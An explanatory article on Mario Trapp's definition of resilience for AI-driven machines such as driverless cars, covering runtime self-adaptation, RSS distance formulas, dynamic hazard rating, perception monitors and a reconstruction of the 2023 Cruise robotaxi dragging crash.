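# Mario Trapp's concept of resilient cognitive systems and its place in research at TU Munich and Fraunhofer IKS

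## What does Mario Trapp mean by resilience?

Mario Trapp, a German safety engineer, defines resilience as "optimizing utility whilst preserving safety in uncertain contexts". The definition appears in Fraunhofer IKS's *The story of resilience, Part 1* (2022), the first of four blog posts in which he set out the idea. It is narrower than the meaning used in many disciplines, the capacity to cope with change or shock. Trapp applies it to cognitive systems, which are software-intensive machines, like driverless cars and mobile robots, that use AI and act in the physical world. Utility is how well the machine gives its users what they want, such as speed, comfort or throughput. A context is uncertain when engineers cannot fully predict or specify it beforehand. A resilient machine in this sense keeps adapting to its surroundings so that it is as useful as it can be without becoming too dangerous.

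Trapp has headed the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems IKS in Munich since January 2018, first as acting director and then permanently from May 2019, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Prof. Dr.-Ing. habil. Mario Trapp*. Since 1 June 2022 he has also been a full professor at the Technical University of Munich, where he holds the Chair of Engineering Resilient Cognitive Systems. He took his doctorate at TU Kaiserslautern in 2005 and ran the embedded systems division of another Fraunhofer institute, IESE, from 2009 to 2017. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Prof. Dr. Mario Trapp*, his research combines model-based safety engineering, in which engineers analyse hazards on explicit models of a system, with the engineering of self-adaptive software, which reconfigures itself while it runs.

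### Designing for the worst case

Safety in this field means keeping risk to an acceptable level. Trapp explains in an interview in Fraunhofer IKS's *Jahresmagazin 2020/2021* that some risk always remains, that society sets the rules for how much is acceptable, and that engineers have to show that their system stays below that level. For electrical and electronic failures in cars, the standard ISO 26262 specifies how they do so.

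They begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment, or HARA. They list the ways in which a function could fail, combine each failure with the situations in which it could occur, and rate every combination on three scales. Exposure (E) is how often the car is in that situation, controllability (C) is how hard it would be for the people involved to avert harm, and severity (S) is how badly someone would be hurt. The three ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D. The higher the level, the more rigorously engineers must guard against the failure. Trapp (2025), in *Resilience Revisited*, a talk from September of that year, took as his example an adaptive cruise control, which regulates a car's speed and its distance to the car ahead, and which starts to accelerate by itself:

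| Situation | Exposure | Controllability | Severity | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, stopping at a pedestrian crossing | E4 | C3 | S2 | C |
| Highway | E4 | C1 | S3 | B |

The highway accident would cause worse injuries, but the pedestrian crossing is rated as the worse case because the driver can correct the car far more easily on the highway. Engineers use the analysis to derive a safety goal. In this example, the car must avoid unintended acceleration of more than 2 m/s² for longer than one second. The goal is assigned the higher of the two levels, ASIL C, and applies in every situation, so even a car that never leaves the highway must have the safeguards required for the pedestrian crossing.

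Trapp argues on the Fraunhofer IKS blog that a machine will work safely only if its developers predict its environment correctly, understand it, specify it and then build for it. They can do this in a controlled environment, but not in an open context, which nobody can fully predict or specify. Fraunhofer IKS gives the examples of a fully autonomous car, which has to drive both on a four-lane highway and in a dense city, and a robot that works closely with a person whose receptivity changes with the time of day.

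If the engineers have missed a situation, the worst case on their list may not be the real worst case, and the ASIL they derived from it may be too low. Adding rules does not solve this problem. "Slow down beside parked trucks, because someone may step out" is a sensible rule, but Trapp objects in Fraunhofer IKS's *The Story of Resilience, Part 2* (2022) that no finite list of such rules covers an infinity of situations. Assuming the worst about everything makes the machine useless. Trapp's example in Fraunhofer IKS's *The Story of Resilience, Part 4* (2023) is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for checking whether a self-driving car keeps enough distance. One of the inputs is how hard a car can brake, and the right value on dry asphalt is wrong in heavy rain or on snow. A car whose software always uses the snow value leaves needlessly large gaps all summer, while one that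 always uses the dry value follows too closely in winter.

### From lakes and ants to software

Trapp traces the term "resilience" back to the 15th century. It began as a legal term, and Francis Bacon later defined it as a physical property, a body's ability to return to its original state after a force has acted on it. Trapp builds on the meaning used in ecology. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) wrote that constancy matters for a device engineered to do specific tasks under a narrow range of predictable conditions, and its designer wants to correct every small departure at once. If a system keeps running into the unexpected, it matters more whether the system persists at all.

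Holling gives the example of a small crater lake in Italy whose ecology held steady for well over a thousand years while the land around it went from steppe to grassland to forest. Then, around 171 BC, the Romans built the Via Cassia, which slightly altered the flow of water, and the lake quickly changed to a different state. Holling concluded from this that natural systems can absorb a great deal of change, but only up to a limit.

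Trapp illustrates resilience with an ant colony. In a new habitat, where its old structures and behaviour no longer work well enough, the colony changes them to survive and thrive. Trapp wants machines to reorganise in the same way. This goes further than Holling's concept of resilience, which Psych Safety's *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* summarises as the ability to absorb disturbance while keeping the same relationships between populations, as the lake did for centuries.

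Trapp credits the French computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie with the first definition of resilience for dependable software. In 2008 Laprie defined it as "the persistence of dependability when facing changes". Dependability here means service that users can justifiably trust, and it covers safety, availability, reliability, confidentiality, integrity and maintainability. In his slides *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie sorted the changes by nature (functional, environmental or technological), by timescale (from seconds to years), and by whether anyone had foreseen them. He expressly included unforeseen changes, such as new types of threat. He also remarked that "resilient" had become a buzzword, used mostly as a substitute for "fault tolerant".

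Trapp reduces this earlier work to three properties. A resilient system responds to a strong change in its operating context, it does so by adapting itself, and the adaptation maintains or improves its essential properties. He presented the same properties and definition in the 2025 talk. The term also appears in general books on AI. Schmiedchen, von Gernler and colleagues' *Künstliche Intelligenz und Wir* (2026), an open-access German volume, has a chapter called "Resilienz" in its part on requirements for the further development of AI.

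### Safety as the limit, utility as the goal

Laprie treated dependability as a whole as the essential property to preserve. Trapp singles out safety and adds utility as something to optimize. His reason is commercial. Companies do not sell machines because they are safe, he writes, but "because they safely provide a competitive functionality". Fraunhofer IKS's *Resilient Software Systems* explicitly presents this as an addition to Laprie, stating that a system must be safe at all times but that end users care most about what it can do.

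Trapp puts the definition in words. Written as an optimization problem, it looks like this. Let *c* be the current context and *k* a configuration of the machine, meaning the components, algorithms and parameter values it is using. *U* is utility, *R* the remaining risk and *R*<sub>acc</sub> the risk that society accepts:

$$k^*(c) = \arg\max_k \; U(k,c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(k,c) \le R_{\text{acc}}$$

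In conventional design, engineers look for a single configuration *k* that satisfies the risk condition in every context they have listed. Trapp allows a different *k* for each context. Any configuration that passes the conventional test also passes in each listed context, so the adaptive machine always has at least as many options, and usually more. In principle, its utility is therefore at least as high, provided it correctly identifies its current context. This is difficult when contexts are uncertain, as they are in Trapp's definition, and the architecture he proposes is largely meant to make it possible.

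Trapp's definition gives strict priority to keeping risk within the limit, so no gain in speed makes up for exceeding it, but the definition doesn't reward further caution below the limit. Worst-case design leaves a car over-protected in most situations. Trapp's approach turns that surplus into utility, so a resilient car could carry more risk on an average day than a conventional one and still be acceptably safe throughout. The ecologist Holling raised a similar problem when he warned that managing a fish population for the maximum sustained yield might raise its chance of extinction. He was still writing about the tension between efficiency and persistence in the National Academy of Engineering's *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996). Trapp's definition calls for both, and whether a machine can achieve both depends on how well it can estimate its risk, since it may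 now operate close to the limit.

A driving example from the 2025 talk shows what separating safety from utility could gain. Conservative safety monitors enforce a worst-case minimum distance. According to Trapp, engineers start to mix comfort into this limit by assuming a comfortable deceleration when they should use the physically possible one. In his example, the braking distance shrinks from 24.1 m to 9.6 m. These numbers fit a car at 50 km/h braking at 4 m/s² and 10 m/s², respectively. If comfort is treated as part of utility, the monitor has to enforce only the shorter distance, and the rest of the software can decide how much more room to leave for a smooth ride. The 9.6 m figure excludes reaction time and assumes a dry road and good tyres, so it indicates how much freedom the software could gain and is not a recommended following distance.

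### Reliability, robustness and resilience

Trapp insists that resilience is distinct from reliability and robustness. A car driving into a snow shower on a country road illustrates the difference. If a wheel sensor breaks, the fault is inside the car, and reliability means keeping such faults from stopping it. If snowflakes speckle the camera image, nothing has broken, and the car only needs to keep driving as before with a poorer picture. This requires robustness, which means functioning correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. Once the snow settles on the road, every component works and the camera image is clear enough, but the car can no longer stop in time at its usual distance. It needs resilience to change how it drives.

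Reliability and resilience are harder to separate in practice. A machine often detects a change of context through an internal symptom, such as high uncertainty in a machine-learning component. Trapp acknowledges this but holds that the cause is external. By 2025 he was speaking of adaptation to "context and system state", which also covers internal problems. Laprie had included physical faults among the changes from the start.

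### Two rival definitions

Other engineers define resilience differently. In *Resilience-By-Design*, Mpidi Bita, Hovemann and Dumitrescu (2025) found 70 entries for "resilience" in the online database of the standards body ISO, selected nine relevant definitions and combined them into one, a system's ability to "maintain its intended functionality and availability despite unexpected disruptive events". These events include cyber-attacks, internal failures, erroneous data and changes in the environment. They represent resilience as a curve of performance over time, along which the system detects the disruption, loses performance, contains the damage and recovers. They call recoverability the most important property.

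The ants in Trapp's example have nothing to recover to, because their old habitat is gone. The larger difference is that the standards-based definition does not mention safety. Mpidi Bita and colleagues treat safety engineering as a neighbouring discipline whose results resilience engineering extends. A car that drove on through a disruption at unacceptable risk could meet their definition but not Trapp's. A car that pulled over and waited would stay within Trapp's risk limit, but it would lose much of its utility and the availability that Mpidi Bita and colleagues want to maintain. Their definition gives more guidance on attacks than Trapp's, which is built around the operating context. They discuss a Jeep that two researchers hacked through its infotainment system. A resilient car would detect the intrusion, isolate that system and reactivate it after the repair.

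Vogel and Langendörfer (2026), in *Resilience as a Dynamical Property of Risk Trajectories in CPSoS*, define resilience through the course that risk takes after a disruption. (CPSoS are cyber-physical systems of systems, that is, networks of computer-controlled machines.) In their model risk rises to a peak *r*<sub>0</sub> and then decays at a rate *λ*, which they call damping:

$$r(t) = r_0 e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad \int_0^\infty r(t)\,dt = \frac{r_0}{\lambda}$$

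The integral is the cumulative impact. A lower peak or a faster recovery reduces it. The paper illustrates this with a model of a solar-powered system in three versions. One does nothing when energy runs short, another switches off non-critical parts once the level has dropped, and the third saves energy early. The third has the lowest peak and the lowest cumulative impact. The paper presents the model as an illustration, not as empirical validation.

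Their formula also shows where they differ from Trapp. Suppose one machine peaks at a risk of 0.2 and recovers at a rate of 0.1 per second, while another peaks at 0.8 and recovers at 0.4 per second. Both have a cumulative impact of 2. If the acceptable risk is 0.5, the second machine exceeds it for more than a second, which Trapp's definition rules out however quickly the machine recovers. Vogel and Langendörfer also measure the peak separately, and Trapp could use that part of their scheme. But the scheme doesn't measure utility, so a car that never left the garage would score very well.

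### Can Trapp's resilience be measured?

Unlike the 2026 model, Trapp's definition comes with no numbers. For a given job, utility is easier to quantify than risk. It can be measured in parcels per hour, minutes per trip or the number of harsh stops, though someone has to decide how to weigh these against each other. A machine can compute a collision probability, but Trapp regards such figures as metrics for monitoring and, on the Fraunhofer IKS blog, leaves it to human engineers to judge whether a system is safe enough.

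Resilience is hard to measure mainly because the definition refers to "uncertain contexts". A reasonable test would put an adaptive machine and a conventional one through the same situations, compare their utility and count every breach of the risk limit. But somebody has to choose those situations, and the definition is meant for situations that nobody could list. Laprie's version has the same problem. *How Resilient is your computer system?* proposes measures for how far a system's dependability mechanisms remain appropriate when the system changes. This is practical for software updates, because engineers can list them. For a car in city traffic, a test can show that one design is more resilient than another on a given set of situations. An overall score would require a probability for every context the car might meet, which nobody has in an open context.

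## How can a system change itself while running and stay safe?

Many machines already adapt while they run, but Mario Trapp objects to how programmers usually build this in. In Fraunhofer IKS's *The Story of Resilience, Part 3* (2022), he describes flags in the code that feed nested if-then-else statements, mixed in with the machine's main functions. These rules miss unforeseen cases, and nobody can list the configurations they produce without reverse-engineering the code. Trapp writes that there can be far more configurations than atoms in the universe. A machine with 115 components and five settings for each has more than 10<sup>80</sup> combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

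Training a neural network to handle the adaptation would spare programmers from writing the rules but make the rules harder to inspect. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* that a learned model has no complete specification and that engineers lack adequate means of analysing what it has learned. Trapp wants adaptation to be based on deterministic models whose conclusions an engineer can trace.

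### Separating the job from the adaptation

Trapp therefore divides the system into two parts. The managed system does the job, such as driving, and a separate managing system monitors and reconfigures it. This keeps all the adaptation logic in one place, where engineers can check and improve it.

The managing system runs in a loop that Trapp takes from the computer scientists Kephart and Chess. Its name, MAPE-K, stands for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge. For a car driving into rain, the steps could look like this:

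1. **Monitor.** The software collects data on the car and its surroundings, such as wheel slip and the state of the wipers.
2. **Analyse.** It checks whether the current configuration still suits the conditions and which others are possible.
3. **Plan.** It selects a new configuration, perhaps with a lower top speed and a longer following distance.
4. **Execute.** It makes the change, and the next round of monitoring shows whether the change helped.

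All four steps draw on the same knowledge about the car's goals, context and condition. Trapp recommends storing it as models at runtime, which are machine-readable versions of the models that engineers use during development. Safety models at runtime are the ones an engineer would use to judge safety, such as hazard analyses and safety concepts. (A safety concept sets out which safeguards the system needs.)

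### Choosing from a fixed set of modes

A managing system could in principle alter the machine in any way at all. For machines that can hurt people, Trapp usually restricts it to mode management. Engineers give each component a set of modes. A path planner, for example, may have several algorithms, each with its own parameters for maximum speed and minimum distance. The engineers also specify the conditions under which each mode is allowed and how it affects utility and safety. They do not specify when to use it. If *K*(*c*) is the set of configurations whose conditions hold in the current context *c*, the managing system looks for the most useful one:

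$$k^*(c) = \arg\max_{k \in K(c)} U(k,c)$$

The risk limit from Trapp's definition has moved into the set *K*(*c*), because the engineers judged the risk when they wrote the conditions.

Unlike a hard-coded if-then-else rule, which sets one response such as "in rain, use planner B", a mode definition can leave the software a choice. It might allow planner B in rain at up to 80 km/h and planner A at up to 60 km/h, and the software then works out which is better for the whole car at that moment.

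Because the permitted configurations are explicit, engineers can verify that none of them is inconsistent and that the software cannot get stuck between them. This makes the machine less flexible, since it can never adopt a configuration that nobody built. Every extra configuration also adds development and testing, so Trapp advises keeping only those that make the most difference to utility. Engineers must also check the switches between configurations, which a car has to make while moving. Twenty configurations allow 380 such switches.

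Some researchers want to verify adaptations during operation as well. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2026) presents SAVE, a method that combines formal verification with a check for conditions that differ from those tested before deployment. In preliminary results, SAVE outperformed controllers that do not adapt.

### The iceberg model

The loop described so far serves only to increase utility. Trapp adds adaptive safety control, the part of the managing system that keeps the remaining risk below the acceptable level. He compares its possible forms to an iceberg. The visible tip is the change, such as a switch to another sensor. Below the waterline is the analysis needed to justify the change, which can extend from the architecture to the safety requirements and then to risk. The deeper the software's own analysis goes, the more flexible the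 machine becomes and the harder it is for engineers to assure its safety.

Trapp's example at the architecture level is a yaw-rate sensor, which measures how fast a car is turning about its vertical axis. When the car drives into a cold, foggy valley, the drop in temperature can disturb the sensor's calibration. While the sensor recalibrates, the managing system replaces it with an estimator, software that supplies an approximate value. The components that use this value then receive lower-quality data, so they may have to switch algorithms or change parameters, which in turn affects other components.

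Engineers can control this chain reaction with contracts. Each configuration has a contract that lists what the configuration assumes about its inputs and surroundings and what it guarantees about its output. If a steering function needs a yaw rate accurate to within one degree per second and the estimator guarantees only three, the managing system cannot combine them. The idea goes back to at least 2007 in Trapp's work, when Trapp, Adler and colleagues proposed in *Runtime adaptation in safety-critical automotive systems* using a car's existing redundancy to keep its critical functions working after errors.

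Sometimes a system has to change its safety requirements as well as its components, because the current requirements no longer suit the situation. On the Fraunhofer IKS blog, Trapp gives the example of a people mover, a driverless shuttle that has to manoeuvre through crowds. Above 5 km/h it follows one safety concept and stops as soon as a pedestrian gets too close. This rule would leave it stuck in a dense crowd, so at a standstill it switches to another concept, in which it monitors whether people are paying attention, edges into gaps and checks that people are moving aside. The software first selects the requirements and then looks for the components that best meet them, so engineers can add a new sensor without rewriting the requirements. They must define the switch carefully, because Trapp's two conditions do not determine which concept applies at 3 km/h, when the shuttle may be slowing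 down from a higher speed or edging forward from a stop.

At the level of risk itself, Trapp leaves the reasoning to human engineers, who write the rules that the software follows.

### A safe distance on a wet road

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the set of minimum-distance rules for driverless cars, is one of Trapp's main examples of a safeguard that does not adapt. He compares it to the light barrier that stops a factory machine when someone reaches in. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, give the formula for the distance to the car ahead (set to zero if the result is negative):

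$$d = v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{u^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}, \qquad u = v_r + a\rho$$

Here *v<sub>r</sub>* and *v<sub>f</sub>* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. If the rear car accelerates at its maximum rate *a* during that time, it reaches the speed *u*. It then brakes at *b<sub>r</sub>*, while the front car brakes at its maximum rate, *b<sub>f</sub>*.

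Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds and a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². If the rear car can brake at 6 m/s² on a dry road, it needs a gap of 22 m. If rain cuts its braking to 4 m/s² and the engineers cautiously leave the front car's value unchanged, it needs 40 m.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) describe other complications besides rain in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. A downhill slope works against the brakes, and the grip a car uses to turn is not available for stopping. They also found that the original formula can miss a collision that happens while both cars are still braking, because it compares where they come to rest.

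Trapp's criticism applies to how engineers use RSS more than to the formula. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its RSS software, states that the values are adjustable inputs and not hard-coded. But the formula has no way to decide which values apply at a given moment, which Trapp's managing system does. Several extensions add a way to decide this, including a risk-aware version of RSS by Oboril and Scholl. Trapp has reservations about such extensions because they often mix the safeguard with the logic that adapts it.

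Koopman and colleagues divide a car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is meant to operate, into small regions called μODDs. A dry, flat road could be one and an icy hill another. Engineers can try to prove a safe distance for each region, but it remains uncertain whether the software has selected the right region.

Real weather has no sharp boundaries. *Fuzzy Interpretation of Operational Design Domains in Autonomous Driving* (Salvi, Weiß and colleagues, 2022) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, so drizzle can count as half wet. In the example above, a braking value halfway between wet and dry gives a gap of 29 m. The team, which includes Trapp and two Intel researchers, simulated one car following another through changing weather, which they modelled as different μODDs. They report that their method handled the changes without endangering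 safety and left more room to optimize utility.

### The moment of switching

A car can be safe before the weather changes and again some time afterwards, but unsafe in between. In the example, the car is 22 m behind another car when the rain starts and suddenly needs a gap of 40 m. Even if it could slow to 18 m/s at once, it would still need a gap of 29 m and take almost four seconds to fall back that far. If the car ahead made an emergency stop in that time, the rear car might hit it.

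Salvi, Weiß and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Safety Implications of Runtime Adaptation to Changing Operating Conditions*, using driving simulations with RSS to compare abrupt and gradual changes to the RSS values. Abrupt changes could lead to critical situations, while gradual changes could avoid violations of the safety model during the transition. But a car that complies with the model can still be in danger, because tyres lose their grip when the road gets wet, however slowly the software changes its values. Gradual adaptation therefore protects the car only if it begins early enough.

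Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* adds two checks for the transition. The software must determine whether the car could still avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead braked hard now, and how long it will take to restore a safe distance. If either result crosses a threshold, the car stops its normal driving task and performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre.

Engineers can also prove mathematically that some switches are safe. Eberhart and colleagues did so for a car pulling over. The first set of rules gets the car to the chosen stopping place if the other vehicles keep a constant speed. If one changes speed, the software switches to rules that only prevent a collision. The proof covers both cases, but it takes the braking rates as given, so the software still has to determine what surface the car is on.

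### Rating a hazard while the car is driving

In his 2025 talk, Trapp applied runtime adaptation to the hazard analysis itself. In his cruise-control example, unintended acceleration rates ASIL C at a city pedestrian crossing (E4, C3, S2) and ASIL B on a highway (E4, C1, S3). Under ISO 26262, the sum of the three numbers determines the level: 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D.

The software estimates at runtime how far each situation applies, instead of applying the higher level everywhere. It uses the car's position, maps and observations of the vehicle to assign values to "city", "highway", "rain", "high speed" and "low speed", and combines them into a rating by fuzzy inference. One of Trapp's slides shows a combination with C2 and S1. With exposure still at E4, the sum is 7, so the level falls to A.

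The safety rating depends heavily on how the software combines the values. Suppose it gives "highway" a weight of 0.9 and "city" a weight of 0.1. A weighted average yields C = 1.2 and S = 2.9, and the total of 8.1 rounds down to ASIL B. The result no longer reflects the pedestrian crossing, even though the software has not ruled it out. In a safer method, which Trapp describes on the Fraunhofer IKS blog, the software drops a safety goal only once it can exclude every situation in which the goal matters.

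A lower rating also cannot change how rigorously engineers developed the car's safeguards, because they finished that work before the car left the factory. The software can only choose among existing functions. On the highway it could allow a function whose safeguards meet level B, but in the city it would have to turn that function off or replace it with one whose safeguards meet level C.

Suppose the car is on a city street under an elevated highway, but its positioning system places it on the highway. The software selects level B, so the car has weaker protection than the hazard analysis requires as it approaches a pedestrian crossing, even though the cruise control may be working as intended. Trapp allows for this in his slides by marking the position, the maps and the vehicle observer each as "ASIL X", meaning that each needs its own integrity level. If a wrong position can remove level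 C protection, the usual logic of ISO 26262 would require level C for the position too, or an independent check on it. Some of the effort saved on the cruise control must therefore be spent on the positioning system. The approach saves the most effort when many functions share the same information about context.

### Can the car recognise its conditions?

All of this depends on perception, for which Trapp's group has published more figures. Fraunhofer IKS's *New approach to mitigate the unknown environmental impact on perception* (2023) describes software that learns which machine-learning components work best in which conditions and reconfigures the combination of sensors accordingly. The institute reports a ten-fold improvement in perception reliability across conditions such as rain, snow and fog. In *Online Identification of Operational Design Domains of Automated Driving System Features*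 (2024), Salvi, Weiss and Trapp had software learn the conditions in which a lane-change assistant meets its requirements. They report a 55% improvement in "scalability", which allows the assistant to operate in a broader operational design domain.

The most detailed results give less support to the safety claim. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) tested a fuzzy monitor that predicts when an object detector will miss something. They ran a publicly available detector on a dataset of 10,000 driving images, dropped those with undefined labels and split the rest into 6,127 for training and 2,626 for validation. The monitor sorted the images into ten groups by weather, scene, time of day and image quality, and classed two groups as unreliable. A dark, low-contrast image of a city street on a clear night represented one of these two. An advantage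 over a neural network is that engineers can read the groups and write the exclusions into the operational design domain (ODD).

The team then tested the monitor on the 87% of validation images that fell within the remaining conditions. They counted how often it caught the detector missing a stopped car ahead and how often it raised a false alarm. As percentages of all images, the results were:

| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Hazardous misses not caught | False alarms |
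|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43.1% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39.1% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 39.6% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 76.9% |
| Fuzzy monitor | 0% | 0.50% | 3.2% |

The fuzzy monitor hardly disturbed normal driving but caught none of the hazardous misses, so in Trapp's terms it preserved utility and added no measurable safety. The 0.50% it let through comes to about 11 images. Salvi and colleagues explain that they had already excluded the worst conditions, which left little safety to gain. Yet even random alarms caught some of these misses, so the figures do not support the paper's claim that the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than other monitors did. The neural network caught the most misses, but it would give a car false alarms on three out of four images.

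### The parallel work at Fraunhofer IESE

Fraunhofer IESE, where Trapp worked until 2017, has developed a similar approach called Dynamic Risk Management. It uses the same MAPE-K loop and divides the analysis into capability assessment, which determines what the machine can safely do at the moment, and risk assessment, which determines how dangerous the situation is. Risk control then uses both results to plan safe behaviour and improve performance. It could, for example, adjust the RSS values while the car is driving.

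For capabilities, IESE uses conditional safety certificates (ConSerts), which resemble the contracts in Trapp's architecture but are designed for machines from different manufacturers. In Schneider and colleagues' example, a hay baler controls the speed and steering of the tractor that pulls it. The baler's manufacturer cannot know in advance how reliable the tractor is, so the tractor reports its safety guarantees when the two machines connect, and the baler can set a maximum speed to match. For risk, IESE's SINADRA framework accounts for factors such as road layout and weather using Bayesian networks, which calculate probabilities from linked causes.

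Schneider and colleagues consider ConSerts fairly easy to build to a high integrity level. They are more cautious about risk assessment because it may rely on AI models, and they leave open whether safety measures for such models can be as effective as those for conventional software. They therefore rely on a simple, conventionally engineered safeguard as the last layer of defence to ensure safety. Ideally, the adaptive layers work so well that the car hardly ever needs it.

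## What should the system do in a situation nobody foresaw?

In a situation nobody foresaw, Trapp wants the machine to react safely and call on its engineers. He does not claim that a resilient system can adapt to everything. A managing system can only choose among configurations that its models describe, and he writes on the Fraunhofer IKS blog that there will always be unknown unknowns, situations that the engineers have not conceived of and the models do not cover.

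### Four kinds of problem

Trapp uses the Cynefin framework, which the management consultant David Snowden developed to support decision-making, to show where adaptation ends. In Trapp's version, a problem is "clear" if engineers can write down every rule needed to handle it. They can then hard-code the rules.

A problem is complicated if engineers know all the important relationships but need a model and expert analysis to find a solution. Trapp's answer to such problems is planned adaptation, in which engineers work out the adaptation rules during development and the running system only checks which rules apply and carries them out.

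In a complex problem, the surroundings vary too much for engineers to analyse them beforehand in enough detail. Trapp allows that such an analysis may be possible in theory but not worth its cost, so what counts as complex is partly an economic question. The system instead does the analysis itself at runtime. It has to deal only with its current situation, needs only one good solution, and can use measurements where engineers would have had to assume the worst case. For example, a car crossing a bridge in a side wind can use the current wind speed instead of the strongest gust ever expected there.

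A problem is chaotic if the machine cannot sense something important, lacks a concept for it, or has no model of how it affects other things. People in this position try something, watch what happens and gradually form new concepts. Trapp thinks machines cannot do this, so they can only react in a safe way, "even though this might mean a complete emergency stop", as he puts it on the Fraunhofer IKS blog.

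Whether a problem is chaotic therefore depends on the machine's models as well as on the world. A flooded underpass is chaotic for a car whose models lack the concept of water depth, but only complex if they include it. Engineers can turn chaotic problems into complex ones by adding such concepts to the models.

Many researchers sound more hopeful than Trapp. In *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021), a survey of the research community, over 70% of participants believed that engineers can build self-adaptive systems to cope with unanticipated change. This only partly conflicts with Trapp's view, because he expects machines to handle unanticipated changes that fall under concepts they already have. The survey also measured beliefs, which are weaker evidence than a working system.

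### The camel in the road

Trapp's example is a driverless car that hits a camel because nobody trained its object detector on camels. He regards this as a machine-learning problem, not an unknown unknown. The models used for adaptation work with more general concepts, so the car only has to detect a solid object, whether a camel, a horse, a tree or an alien spaceship, and apply the rule that it cannot drive through one.

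This handles any new object that is dangerous because it is solid and in the way, provided that some sensor detects it, even without recognising it. But knowing that an object is solid is little help in predicting what it will do next. A camel, unlike a tree, may step into the lane. Other hazards have little to do with solidity. A fallen power line is dangerous even though it is thin enough to drive over, and floodwater can hide a hole in the road. Braking for every unrecognised shape also makes the car less useful, because it will brake for drifting plastic bags.

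### Learning from the failure afterwards

In Trapp's concept, when a machine reaches the limits of its models, it reports the situation, engineers extend the models or change its goals, and the improved version goes into operation. This process can be called an evolution loop. Trapp wants the report to include both the situation and the reason for the failure. A message such as "no permitted configuration for standing water of unknown depth" would help an engineer more quickly than hours of camera footage. Engineers can also use the loop to improve adaptations that worked, but not very well.

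Shadow mode lets engineers test a component before it controls the vehicle. The component processes live data in vehicles on the road, but its output does not affect the driving. If it would have braked for no reason, engineers find out without endangering anyone. Shadow mode cannot show how other drivers would have responded to a manoeuvre that never took place, and it reveals only the unknown situations the vehicles happen to meet.

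All of this helps the next car, or the same car a month later, but the people near the car when the surprise occurs depend entirely on it reacting safely.

### When the safe reaction causes harm

In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then made her injuries much worse with a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. The car did not use Trapp's architecture, but the crash is a good test of the fallback he proposes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from the partly redacted reports of an investigation Cruise commissioned. Trapp co-edited the conference proceedings in which the paper appeared.

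The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were crossing an intersection side by side when the Nissan hit a woman on the far crosswalk. She ended up in the robotaxi's lane. The times below are relative to the robotaxi's own impact:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h. |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane. Immediate braking would still prevent a collision. |
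| −0.25 s | The robotaxi's software sends steering and braking commands. |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h, and its software registers a side impact. |
| 1.78 s | The car stops with the pedestrian underneath. |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 12 km/h. |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car, which is already moving. |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car slows down. |
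| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 6 m. |

The camel principle worked here, though too late. The software no longer tracked the woman as a pedestrian, but it detected "occupied space" in the lane, which its programmers had told it to treat as a person. It ordered hard braking, but the car slowed by less than 1 km/h before the impact.

Other parts of the sequence match the gaps Trapp describes. The woman was so close to the car that its bodywork largely hid her from the lidar sensors. The software had been tracking her and the Nissan on converging paths, but apparently had no way to represent a collision between them. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout the dragging, but the software did not recognise that a person was trapped.

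According to Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after a side impact. The aim was to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that the risk in this condition need not be minimal. Cruise may have chosen an immediate pullover because the public and local officials had criticised its cars for blocking traffic, though the investigators do not give this reason in their report.

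The crash exposes two weaknesses in a safe fallback. First, a machine has to detect that it is in a situation it cannot handle. The robotaxi's software had a definite diagnosis and a matching response, but no way to tell that the diagnosis was wrong. Second, even a machine that detects the problem must choose an action, and the safe action depends on the facts. Pulling over is sensible after a scraped door but terrible with someone under the car. A much cruder check ended the manoeuvre by measuring wheel slip, without information about its cause. Without that check, the car might have gone on for up to 30 m.

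Trapp's architecture suggests an answer, although this is an inference from it and not his own account of the crash. Engineers could write a separate safety concept for the time after a collision, just as the driverless shuttle in his earlier example has a separate concept for starting in a crowd. The car would have to stay where it is until its software could rule out a person near or under it, or until a human had checked. The robotaxi had enough information to follow this rule, whichever side of the car had been hit, because it had registered a collision and its software had already classified the object ahead as a presumed person. Remote staff were connected little more than three seconds after the first stop. Koopman recommends much the same, including a brief wait for remote assistance.

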